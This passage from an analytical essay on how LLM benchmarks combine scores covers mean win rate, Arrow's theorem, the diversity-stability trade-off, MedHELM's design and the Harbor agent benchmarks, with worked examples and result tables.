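To find a model's win rate on one scenario, count the models it beats and divide by the number of other models. The mean win rate is the average of these shares over all scenarios:

mean win rate = (1/*S*) × Σ (models beaten on scenario *s*) / (*m* − 1)

Here *S* is the number of scenarios and *m* is the number of models.

Liang and colleagues explained this choice when they launched HELM Lite. Its accuracy scores include exact match, F1 and other measures, and they considered averaging such different measures "dubious semantically". Counting wins avoids the problem because it only requires knowing which of two models did better. They admitted that a mean win rate has little meaning on its own, since it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

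Adding models to the comparison can even change which one leads. Suppose a benchmark has three scenarios and two models, and A beats B on two of the three. A leads with a mean win rate of 2/3 to B's 1/3. The testers then add C and D, which are both worse than B on every scenario. The order is A, B, C, D on the first two scenarios and B, C, D, A on the third. A's mean win rate is still 2/3, but B's rises to 7/9, so B now leads.

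| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beats 3 of 3 | Beats 3 of 3 | Beats 0 of 3 | 6/9 (or 2/3) |
| B | Beats 2 of 3 | Beats 2 of 3 | Beats 3 of 3 | 7/9 |
| C | Beats 1 of 3 | Beats 1 of 3 | Beats 2 of 3 | 4/9 |
| D | Beats 0 of 3 | Beats 0 of 3 | Beats 1 of 3 | 1/9 |

B now leads, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on two of the three scenarios. On the third, C and D fall between B and A, so A's one loss to B counts for more. In effect, mean win rate measures the distance between two models by how many other models rank between them.

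If C and D were smaller versions of B, B's developer could put B in first place just by submitting them. This can also happen by accident, because HELM kept adding models, many of which were variants of one another.

### Arrow's theorem

The problem extends beyond mean win rate. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining several voters' rankings into one has some such defect. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies his theorem to benchmarks by treating the models as candidates and the tasks as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics as voters instead. HELM has to combine rankings across both scenarios and metrics, because the most accurate model varies by scenario and the best model on a given scenario varies by metric.

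With at least three models, no method that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- Its result is a consistent order, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter puts A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two models.
- No single voter always decides the result.

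Each familiar method breaks one of them:

| Method | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | The order of A and B can depend on other models |
| Pairwise majority (A beats B if more voters prefer A) | The result can be circular |
| Ranking by accuracy alone | One voter decides everything |

The theorem doesn't apply to BIG-bench's average because the average uses the sizes of the scores as well as the rankings. But averaging treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another.

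The theorem implies only that a method must fail for some combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues used HELM's published results to test whether such combinations occur in real benchmarks.

### Circular majorities in HELM's MMLU results

Gordienko and colleagues used HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are history, but the problem doesn't depend on how good they are. These are the results of three of them on formal logic:

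| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo (65%) | Qwen1.5 14B (49%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (40%) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 14B (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.41 s) | GPT-4 Turbo (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo (1.00 byte) | GPT-4 Turbo (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 14B (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 Turbo beats Qwen on accuracy and length, Qwen beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 Turbo on time and length. Each model therefore beats one of the others on two of the three metrics and loses to the other on two, so no ranking of the three models agrees with the majority of metrics for every pair.

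The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they searched many combinations for cycles and counted a subject if any one combination produced one. They tried every set of three metrics out of six, and there are over 1,500 ways to choose three models from 22.

Some of the metrics are also odd to count in the ranking. The correct answer to an MMLU question is one letter, so a two-byte answer probably just has an extra space or similar character. In the example, this difference affects the ranking as much as a 16-point gap in accuracy. Without length, only accuracy and time would remain, and they order two of the three pairs differently. The reader would then clearly see a trade-off between accuracy and speed.

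A more useful figure is how often a majority vote gives a consistent ranking for a particular set of models and metrics. Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models and compared the results with random rankings:

| Size of the comparison | HELM's MMLU results | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 metrics | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 models, 3 metrics | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 models, 3 metrics | 80.0% | 14.2% |
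| 9 models, 4 metrics | 58.5% | Under 0.1% |

Cycles are therefore unlikely when a hospital is choosing among three models, but they are likely on a public leaderboard with dozens of models and several different metrics.

### Changes of order when a model joins

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles and always gives the same order as mean win rate, but it has the instability shown in the example with A and B. To see how often this instability occurs, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed order.

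In high school world history, the new model, Llama 2 13B, was less accurate than the other 15 models. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so adding it moved Claude down one place on time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. This dropped Claude from third place overall to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 72B and GPT-3.5.

The count of 44 also has a weakness, because a subject counts if any of the 105 pairs among the fifteen models changes order, even if the two models were almost tied. Still, the history example involves models near the top, where readers pay most attention, and the added model was a weak one that few of those readers would have considered.

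### When a sound ranking exists

Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for any combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Larger models tend to be both slower and more accurate, for instance. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, in which the order of two models also doesn't depend on the others:

- **Single-peaked:** it is possible to arrange the models along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
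- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one group entirely above the other. Different metrics may prefer different groups.
- **Nearly unanimous:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings require an odd number of metrics. Each of the three patterns is sufficient for a consistent ranking, but none is necessary.

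How often the patterns occur depends heavily on the metrics. HELM records four versions of exact match for MMLU, which differ only in how much extra text or variation in format they forgive. The researchers combined these with time and length in sets of three:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
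| Two versions of accuracy, one of time or length | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, plus time and length | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The top row is weak evidence that voting works, because its three metrics are nearly identical and so almost always agree. In the middle row, the two versions of accuracy can usually outvote the other metric, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy. Only the bottom row has metrics that measure different things, and a majority vote among them fails to give a consistent ranking about a fifth of the time.

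A consistent ranking can also be a bad one. On questions about human ageing, Gordienko and colleagues present these results as a case where the method works:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length | Place by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 0.406 s | 1.000 byte | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 0.380 s | 1.013 bytes | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.7% | 0.472 s | 1.027 bytes | 3 |

The rankings are single-peaked, and GPT-4 is a reasonable winner. But GPT-4 Turbo comes last, below a model that is more than nine points less accurate, because its answers took about a tenth of a second longer and were on average about a hundredth of a byte longer. Few people who need correct answers would accept that order. A majority vote ignores the size of each difference, and no condition on the rankings, such as single-peakedness, can restore that information.

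When the patterns fail, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking the majority ranking directly. If it is circular, one model may still beat every other. If none does, they recommend reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that shortlist by whatever matters most in the application. With accuracy, time and length as the metrics, a full ranking existed in 81% of their HELM comparisons, and one model beat all the others in 84%. The shortlist is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it shows readers how far the results narrow the choice and when they have to apply their own priorities.

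### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt asked whether a benchmark can be varied and still give a stable ranking. Their measure of diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

diversity = 1 − 12 × Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*n*² × (*m*³ − *m*))

*R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks over all *n* tasks, *R̄* is the average of these sums, and *m* is the number of models. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with models A to D, the rank sums are 6, 5, 8 and 11, so diversity is 1 − (12 × 21) / (9 × 60), or about 0.53.

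They measure instability by looking for the changes that disturb the ranking most while leaving the order of the models on each task the same. They define these changes differently for the two kinds of benchmark:

- **Benchmarks that use win rates, such as HELM:** they start with the top fifth of the models and add whichever of the remaining models cause the most disruption.
- **Benchmarks that average scores, such as BIG-bench:** they replace some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which moves all the scores on that task towards chance.

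Random answers on one test can change which model has the higher average. Suppose model X scores 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tests, and model Y scores 70% and 75%. X leads on average, 75% to 72.5%. If half of the first test's answers become random, X's score on that test falls to about 70% and Y's to about 60%. X still wins that test, but Y now leads on average, 67.5% to 65%.

Among seven benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones were much less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96. Zhang and Hardt give exact figures for three of the seven:

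| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (first version) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The group also included BIG-Bench Hard, but not the full BIG-bench.

They tested eleven rankings based on win rates, three of them from HELM (accuracy, fairness and robustness, with 67 models each). The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to estimate missing scores. In over half of these rankings, adding weak models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the list.

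These are worst cases found by computer search, so ordinary changes would disturb the rankings less. It is also debatable whether the changes to the averages are irrelevant. The researchers allowed up to about 99% of a test's answers to become random, which almost removes the test from the average. Someone who had chosen that test for a reason would consider this a relevant change.

The trade-off also follows partly from how it is defined. If tests disagree about which model is better, the overall ranking has to depend on how much each test counts. A benchmark that repeats one test a hundred times gives a perfectly stable ranking, but it measures only one thing. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer narrower benchmarks, but good reason not to trust a single ranking from benchmarks meant to be broad, such as HELM and BIG-bench.

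### Averaging the scores instead

HELM's later leaderboards went back to averages, which is one way to stop weak models from changing the order. Stanford CRFM (2025) reports mean scores for HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long texts, and CRFM also reports them for HELM Arabic. A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models are on the list, so using it removes the drawback that Liang and colleagues had admitted.

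The choice of rule affects the results. The table lists the five models with the highest mean scores on HELM Long Context, along with their mean win rates. The win rates are calculated from the published scores of all 11 models, counting a tie as no win.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.68 |
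| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 leads either way, but Llama 4 Maverick is fifth by mean score and second by win rate, because the five tests have very different spreads. On HotPotQA, where models combine facts from several documents, scores run from 0.35 to 0.70. On summaries of novels, they run only from 0.110 to 0.176, because the metric measures overlap with a reference summary, which is low even for good summaries. The gap between the best and worst model on HotPotQA therefore counts about five times as much in the mean as the gap on summaries, even if nobody decided that summaries matter less.

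Win rates have the opposite fault, because they ignore the size of a difference. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on summaries by only 0.001, and this counts as a full win, even though a difference that small isn't meaningful with only 100 questions per test.

Rescaling scores before averaging them can help. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard set the zero point at the score expected from guessing. A score of 75% on a test with two options becomes 50%, because it is halfway between guessing and perfect. With four options, 75% becomes about 67%. For tests such as competition mathematics, where a guess is almost never right, the zero point stays at 0%.

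This corrects for easy guessing but not for the problem with summaries, which is at the top of the scale. It also assumes that going from random guessing to a perfect score is worth the same on every test. For BIG-bench, a perfect score at guessing films from emojis would then count as much as one at causal reasoning, which is the assumption Burnell and colleagues criticised.

### Publishing every answer

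Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the result for each test question, so that others can check details lost in the average. In an analysis they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They name HELM as a good example. According to the documentation in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the HELM website still has a page for inspecting individual prompts and responses.

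A study of breast cancer screening shows what detailed results can reveal. An AI system did better overall than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists with the system, but knowing about these errors would give it a reason to use both.

Published answers are useful only if someone has the time and skill to examine them. HELM's first version involved over 17 million queries, so nobody will read them all. A hospital could pick out the MedQA questions about drug doses, but only if it or someone else had labelled them first. Burnell and colleagues ask benchmark makers to add such labels and admit that this takes a lot of work.

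Small groups of questions also give unreliable results, so a hospital that checks 20 topics will probably find one where the model looks unusually weak by chance. Burnell and colleagues advise deciding in advance which features to examine, which is easier for a hospital with a specific use in mind than for someone browsing.

A benchmark that keeps its questions private to avoid contamination could still publish the score and topic label for each question, which would be enough for readers to find weak areas.

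### Letting readers set the weights

HELM's team thought that different users should prefer different models. In HELM Lite's 2023 results, GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but Liang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo was best on the medical exam questions, Llama 2 70B on recalling facts without a source text, and Yi 34B on questions about stories. This suggests letting each reader decide how much every scenario and metric counts, which HELM's table makes possible by labeling each score and listing it separately.

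Readers who know what they want can still find it hard to express as weights. Suppose a publisher cares mostly about summarising novels and uses HELM Long Context to choose a model. Llama 4 Scout has the best score on that test, 0.176, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 0.174. If the publisher gives summaries 90% of the weight and divides the rest equally among the other tests, GPT-4.1 still ranks first. Scout takes the lead only when summaries have nearly 99% of the weight, because its lead there is tiny compared with its deficits elsewhere. That may be the right outcome, since a lead of 0.002 could easily be luck, but a reader who gives summaries 90% of the weight would probably not expect it.

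Weights work differently in a majority vote. Gordienko and colleagues suggest giving an important metric several votes, which keeps single-peaked and group-separable rankings intact. In their example about human ageing, GPT-4 Turbo comes last when accuracy, time and length have one vote each. It ties with both other models when accuracy has two votes, and comes first when accuracy has three, because accuracy can then outvote time and length together. No number of votes lets a reader specify that nine points of accuracy are worth a tenth of a second but one point isn't.

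For many decisions, minimum requirements are simpler than weights. A hospital could rule out any model that is badly calibrated or loses too much accuracy when questions contain typos, then choose the most accurate remaining model. It would have to set those limits, but it wouldn't have to decide how many points of calibration are worth one point of accuracy.

Both approaches are harder to use with BIG-bench, because a reader would first have to sort its 204 tasks into groups and decide which groups matter. Both approaches also need scores for whatever the reader cares about. For example, the first version of HELM had no scenario for clinical notes, and changing the weights on its other scenarios can't make up for that.

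## Suites that combine open contribution with central curation

Stanford and its partners have since built MedHELM, a separate benchmark for medicine that does include clinical notes. It is one of several newer suites that combine open contribution with central control, so these suites are a good test of whether the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" still apply.

### HELM's later leaderboards

After 2022, HELM grew into a family of leaderboards that share its software. Stanford CRFM lists work on models that handle images, audio and tables, on text-to-image models, and on business uses, along with leaderboards for finance and regulatory compliance. The family also includes the safety test AIR-Bench.

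Many of these leaderboards reuse existing tests. For HELM Arabic, Stanford CRFM chose seven widely used benchmarks. For HELM Long Context, it chose five tasks from three published benchmarks, preferring recent ones that models hadn't saturated. Neither announcement starts by classifying what Arabic speakers or readers of long documents need, so in this respect the two leaderboards resemble SuperGLUE more than the first HELM. Like the first HELM, though, Long Context lists what it leaves out: images, realistic conversations and tool use.

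Rankings on Long Context correlated at 0.90 with those on HELM Capabilities, a general leaderboard. The correlation was this high even though the team had chosen models that all did well on Capabilities, which usually weakens a correlation. The new tests therefore seem to have added little information for choosing among these models.

HELM Arabic has a possible conflict of interest, because Stanford made the leaderboard with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. The rule against reasoning before answering also kept out some possible competitors. Stanford published every request and response, so outsiders can check the result.

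### Who made MedHELM's classification

MedHELM follows HELM's original method much more closely. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the MedHELM team came from a Stanford centre for biomedical informatics, the technology staff of Stanford Health Care and a health group at Microsoft.

For *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) started with tasks from a review in the medical journal JAMA of how researchers test language models in health care. With one clinician, they organised these into a draft list of 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories. They then asked 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties to assign each subcategory to a category, and the clinicians' choices matched the draft 96.7% of the time. The clinicians rated the draft's coverage of routine medical work at 4.21 out of 5 and left 107 comments, which the team used to expand the list to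 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

The 96.7% figure shows that the labels are clear, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. Almost anyone would put "scheduling resources and staff" under administration, even if the list missed half of what hospitals do. The rating and the additional tasks are better evidence of completeness. MedHELM started from a review of research, which reflects what researchers happened to study, so its starting point has the same weakness as HELM's use of conference tracks. However, MedHELM's team then asked people who do the work.

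### Filling the empty categories

HELM's team mostly settled for datasets that already existed in 2022, but MedHELM's team also created new benchmarks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the Nature Medicine version of the paper, describes 37 benchmarks. Of these, 19 already existed, five came from medical datasets that nobody had yet turned into tests for language models, and 13 were new. There were too few tests of administrative work, so the team worked with Stanford Health Care to make some from real hospital tasks such as sorting referrals. Twelve of the 13 new benchmarks use patient records.

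Every subcategory now has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have only one, so a subcategory's score is often just the score on a single dataset. The team tested nine models, with these results:

| Category | Benchmarks | Range of the models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
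| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini had the highest win rates on MedHELM, at 66% each. The best argument for building MedHELM is that all nine models did badly at calculating medical values and assigning billing codes, even though leading models score about 99% on MedQA, the licensing exam benchmark.

The team also argues that general benchmarks can't reliably predict medical performance, because GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile on general leaderboards to the 56th on MedHELM, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th to the 44th. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of each drop may only reflect stronger competition on MedHELM. GPT-4o ranked fifth of nine models there, so it matched or beat 56% of them, counting itself. No rank among nine models gives 80% or 86%, so the general percentiles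 presumably come from longer lists that include weaker models.

### One main metric per benchmark

MedHELM differs most from the original HELM in its metrics. Each benchmark has one main metric, chosen to suit the type of answer. Most benchmarks with fixed answers use exact match. For free text, a jury of three language models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings.

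Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers to check the jury. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. But Bedi and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury's figure, which is too wide to conclude that the jury does better. For written clinical notes alone, the jury agreed with clinicians less (0.31) than a simple measure of word overlap did (0.45), though these figures are even less certain. The three jurors were also among the nine models under test, so they could have favoured their own answers. Other combinations of judges gave similar rankings, which reduces that concern.

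The jury also complicates comparisons between categories. The team used it for all the note-writing tests and none of the administrative ones, and the jurors gave almost every model nearly full marks for clarity. Some of the gap between those two categories in the table may come from how they were scored.

Using a jury is also expensive. Testing one model costs between $805 and $1,850. For GPT-4o mini, generating the answers cost about $39 and having the jury rate them cost about $766, according to the preprint.

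MedHELM has separate benchmarks for risks such as invented facts, wrong doses and racial bias, a practice that Bommasani and colleagues criticised when they launched HELM. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* acknowledges that the team does not systematically assess calibration, which it calls crucial for clinical use. A hospital that wanted to rule out badly calibrated models would therefore have to run its own calibration tests.

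### What a hospital can add

MedHELM's software lets outsiders run their own tests. According to the documentation, Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM*, a user supplies a prompt, a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and a settings file that lists the metrics, with the main metric first. The example there uses yes-or-no questions about clinical notes. A doctor with 40 questions about drug reactions could test several models with her own prompt and metric. She would have much the same control as a BIG-bench contributor, but her test wouldn't automatically join the public leaderboard.

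That leaderboard is more centrally controlled. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) contrasts HELM, where Stanford decides which models to test, with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which took public submissions. MedHELM's team does let researchers ask to have their model tested on its private datasets, and then publishes the scores. Fourteen of the 37 benchmarks are private, which protects patients and keeps the questions out of training data, but makes MedHELM less open to outside checks than HELM usually is.

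### HELM in maintenance mode

When HELM moved to volunteer maintenance on 1 June 2026, it stopped adding new features to its software and new evaluations to its leaderboards. The maintainers still welcome notable scenarios and models, fixes for significant bugs, and repairs when an outside service changes. Contributors have to describe their proposal and wait for a reply before sending code. They may also make their own version of the software under its open licence. The policy mentions the maintainers' limited time but doesn't explain why the project moved to volunteer maintenance.

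These rules make HELM's software more like a selective bottom-up collection. The maintainers judge a new scenario by how notable it is, not by whether it fills a gap in the classification. Accepted scenarios get no official results, so outsiders can extend what the software can test but not what the leaderboards cover.

MedHELM, the medical branch, continues separately with its own software package, which reached version 0.8.0 in September 2026. On the package's page, its developers invite hospitals to contribute private datasets. They are also considering new subcategories to accommodate HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. They would then be adding subcategories to fit an existing dataset, whereas a top-down design chooses the categories first.

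There may be a good reason to do it anyway. HealthBench tests something like patients asking a chatbot for advice with no doctor involved, while MedHELM's classification describes the work of health-care staff and researchers. HealthBench therefore shows a gap in MedHELM's classification, much as advertising copy showed one in HELM's first classification.

### Harbor Adapters: many contributors, one format

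Harbor began with the opposite problem, that many tests for AI agents already existed but were hard to run together. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and try again. Most agent benchmarks have their own formats and scoring programs, so connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents one pair at a time takes *m* × *n* connections. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce this to *m* + *n* by connecting every benchmark and agent to one shared format. For 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, that means 102 connections instead of 1,760.

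A task in this format has an instruction, an environment, tests that check the result, and a solution that shows the task is possible. Dozens of contributors from universities and companies ported more than 80 benchmarks to the format. They influenced what the collection contains, but had much less influence on what each test measures, because their job was to reproduce the original benchmarks.

Each port must pass an automated check and get approval from one to three trained reviewers and the team's lead. The contributor also runs a parity experiment, testing the same agent on the original and the port under matched conditions, usually three times each. Suppose the agent scores 50%, 52% and 54% on the original and 51%, 53% and 55% on the port. The averages are 52% and 53%, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the port passes.

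A check like this would probably have caught the discrepancy between the programs that scored MMLU. It is less sensitive when scores are noisy, because the permitted gap grows with the standard errors. Contributors also tested only a sample of some benchmarks, such as 100 of the 4,428 problems in the mathematics test Omni-MATH. A port that copies the original's mistakes can also pass.

### Fifty-four benchmarks, mostly one ranking

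Shi and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They tested each model with its developer's own agent harness and with Terminus-2, a harness all eight shared. Each model attempted each task three times with each harness, for a total of about 318,000 attempts that used 226 billion tokens and cost more than $300,000. An average attempt used roughly 710,000 tokens, about a thousand times as many as an average HELM query in 2022. As with HELM, companies whose models were being tested supported the work.

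Much of this effort reproduced the same ranking. One factor accounted for most of the variation among the 16 combinations of model and harness. The researchers then picked benchmarks one by one to represent the rest. After 12, every remaining benchmark correlated at 0.7 or more with one they had already picked. Within a benchmark, three representative tasks reproduced the ranking with an average correlation of about 0.92.

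These figures probably exaggerate the redundancy, because the eight models range from flagships to very small ones such as GPT-5 nano, and models that differ so much in general ability will rank similarly on almost any test. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Three tasks that reproduce the order of 16 known combinations may do worse on new models, and Shi and colleagues cite research in which predictions from small subsets failed on stronger models.

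Hard tests weren't necessarily informative. Scores on BigCodeBench, a difficult programming test, were largely predictable from other benchmarks, while StrongReject, an easy safety test, added information the others didn't provide. Shi and colleagues conclude that designers should try to cover distinct abilities rather than focus on difficulty.

### From 6,627 tasks to 82

Their own short benchmark, Harbor-Index, nevertheless starts by selecting for difficulty, as BIG-Bench Hard did:

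1. Keep the tasks that three leading models solved in no more than a third of 18 attempts. This left 1,311.
2. Have a language model check that each task's tests match its instruction and that the difficulty is genuine. This left 307.
3. Have 14 human reviewers repeat the check. This left just over 110.
4. Let a panel of three senior reviewers choose 100 for difficulty, diversity and insight.
5. Study the failed attempts, repair faulty tasks, and drop those that stay broken or become too easy. This left 82, from 29 benchmarks.

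The first step discards easy tasks, even informative ones, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own advice. The later steps improve on BIG-Bench Hard's filters because people read the tasks and examined the failures.

After that reading, the reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task from SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, checked log messages for exact wording that the instruction never specified, so a correct solution could fail. In four tasks from GAIA2, the ported version never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, and every attempt timed out. The fault was apparently in the port, so the earlier checks had missed it.

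The share of broken tasks in the whole collection may be much lower than a third. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken and nobody can solve them, while 95 of the other 950 are sound but very hard. A filter for difficulty keeps 145 tasks, of which 34% are broken, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. Anyone who selects the hardest tasks from an open collection also selects the broken ones that nobody can solve, and needs to budget for people to find them.

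### What Harbor-Index measures

Nine models took the finished test in 2026. These are the results for five of them, with the approximate cost of a full run:

| Model | Developer's harness or Claude Code | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% ($178) | 19.5% ($155) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% ($269) | 15.9% ($293) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% ($74) | 11.0% ($89) |
| GLM 5.2 | 8.5% ($205) | 9.8% ($52) |
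| Kimi K2.6 | 6.1% ($191) | 8.5% ($33) |

Aali and colleagues' results suggest reporting scores under both a shared prompt and one tailored to each model. Testing agents with both a shared harness and a tailored one applies the same idea, but it worked only partly here. The first three models did better with their own developers' harnesses than with Terminus-2, the shared one. GLM and Kimi had to use Anthropic's Claude Code as their second harness, and did worse with it than with Terminus-2.

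The scores are also rough. Each model attempted each task once per harness, so 28.0% means 23 of 82 tasks, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also at a disadvantage, because it was one of the three models whose failures determined which tasks were hard enough to keep. Scoring is pass or fail, even for tasks where the original benchmark measured how much faster the agent made a program. Shi and colleagues classed 361 failures as near misses, but these score the same as complete failures.

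### Who decides what

| Suite | Who selects the tests | Who sets the main metric | Who fixes the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Long Context | Stanford's team, from existing benchmarks | Stanford's team, partly following the original papers | Stanford's team |
| MedHELM | Its team, using a classification that clinicians checked | Its team, separately for each benchmark | Its team |
| Harbor Adapters | Contributors, with reviewers' approval | The original benchmarks' makers | The original makers for the tasks, users for the agent |
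| Harbor-Index | Reviewers, after a filter for difficulty | Mostly the original makers, with some scores converted to pass or fail | Harbor's team |

Harbor-Index shows the difference between two meanings of "top-down" that Anthropic's post and the HELM paper did not distinguish. It is top-down in Anthropic's sense because experts chose its tasks. In the HELM paper's sense, it is a carefully edited bottom-up collection, because the reviewers had a standard for what makes a good task but the team describes no classification of abilities or uses that the tasks had to cover. MedHELM is top-down in both senses, even though about half of its benchmarks came from elsewhere.

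### Which of HELM's principles survive

Later suites have kept HELM's standard testing conditions more than any other part of its design. MedHELM gave every model the same prompts, and Harbor's contributors put more work into making conditions match than HELM's team did in 2022.

Both suites still have broad coverage, but only MedHELM has a classification that lets readers find the gaps. Readers can see which fields Harbor-Index's 82 tasks come from, but they have no list to compare those fields with. A field may be absent because its tasks were easy, broken or never ported.

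HELM's third principle, using several metrics for every scenario, has mostly disappeared. Shi and colleagues credit HELM with this kind of reporting, but their main results are pass rates and costs. MedHELM likewise reports one main score per benchmark and the cost of testing each model. Of HELM's seven metrics, only accuracy and a form of efficiency remain standard in both.

A pass rate doesn't show whether an agent damaged something else while reaching a correct result, or whether it would still succeed if the instruction contained typos. Harbor's team released the full records of its large evaluation, so other researchers can look for side effects without paying to repeat the runs, but they would need new runs to test the effect of typos.
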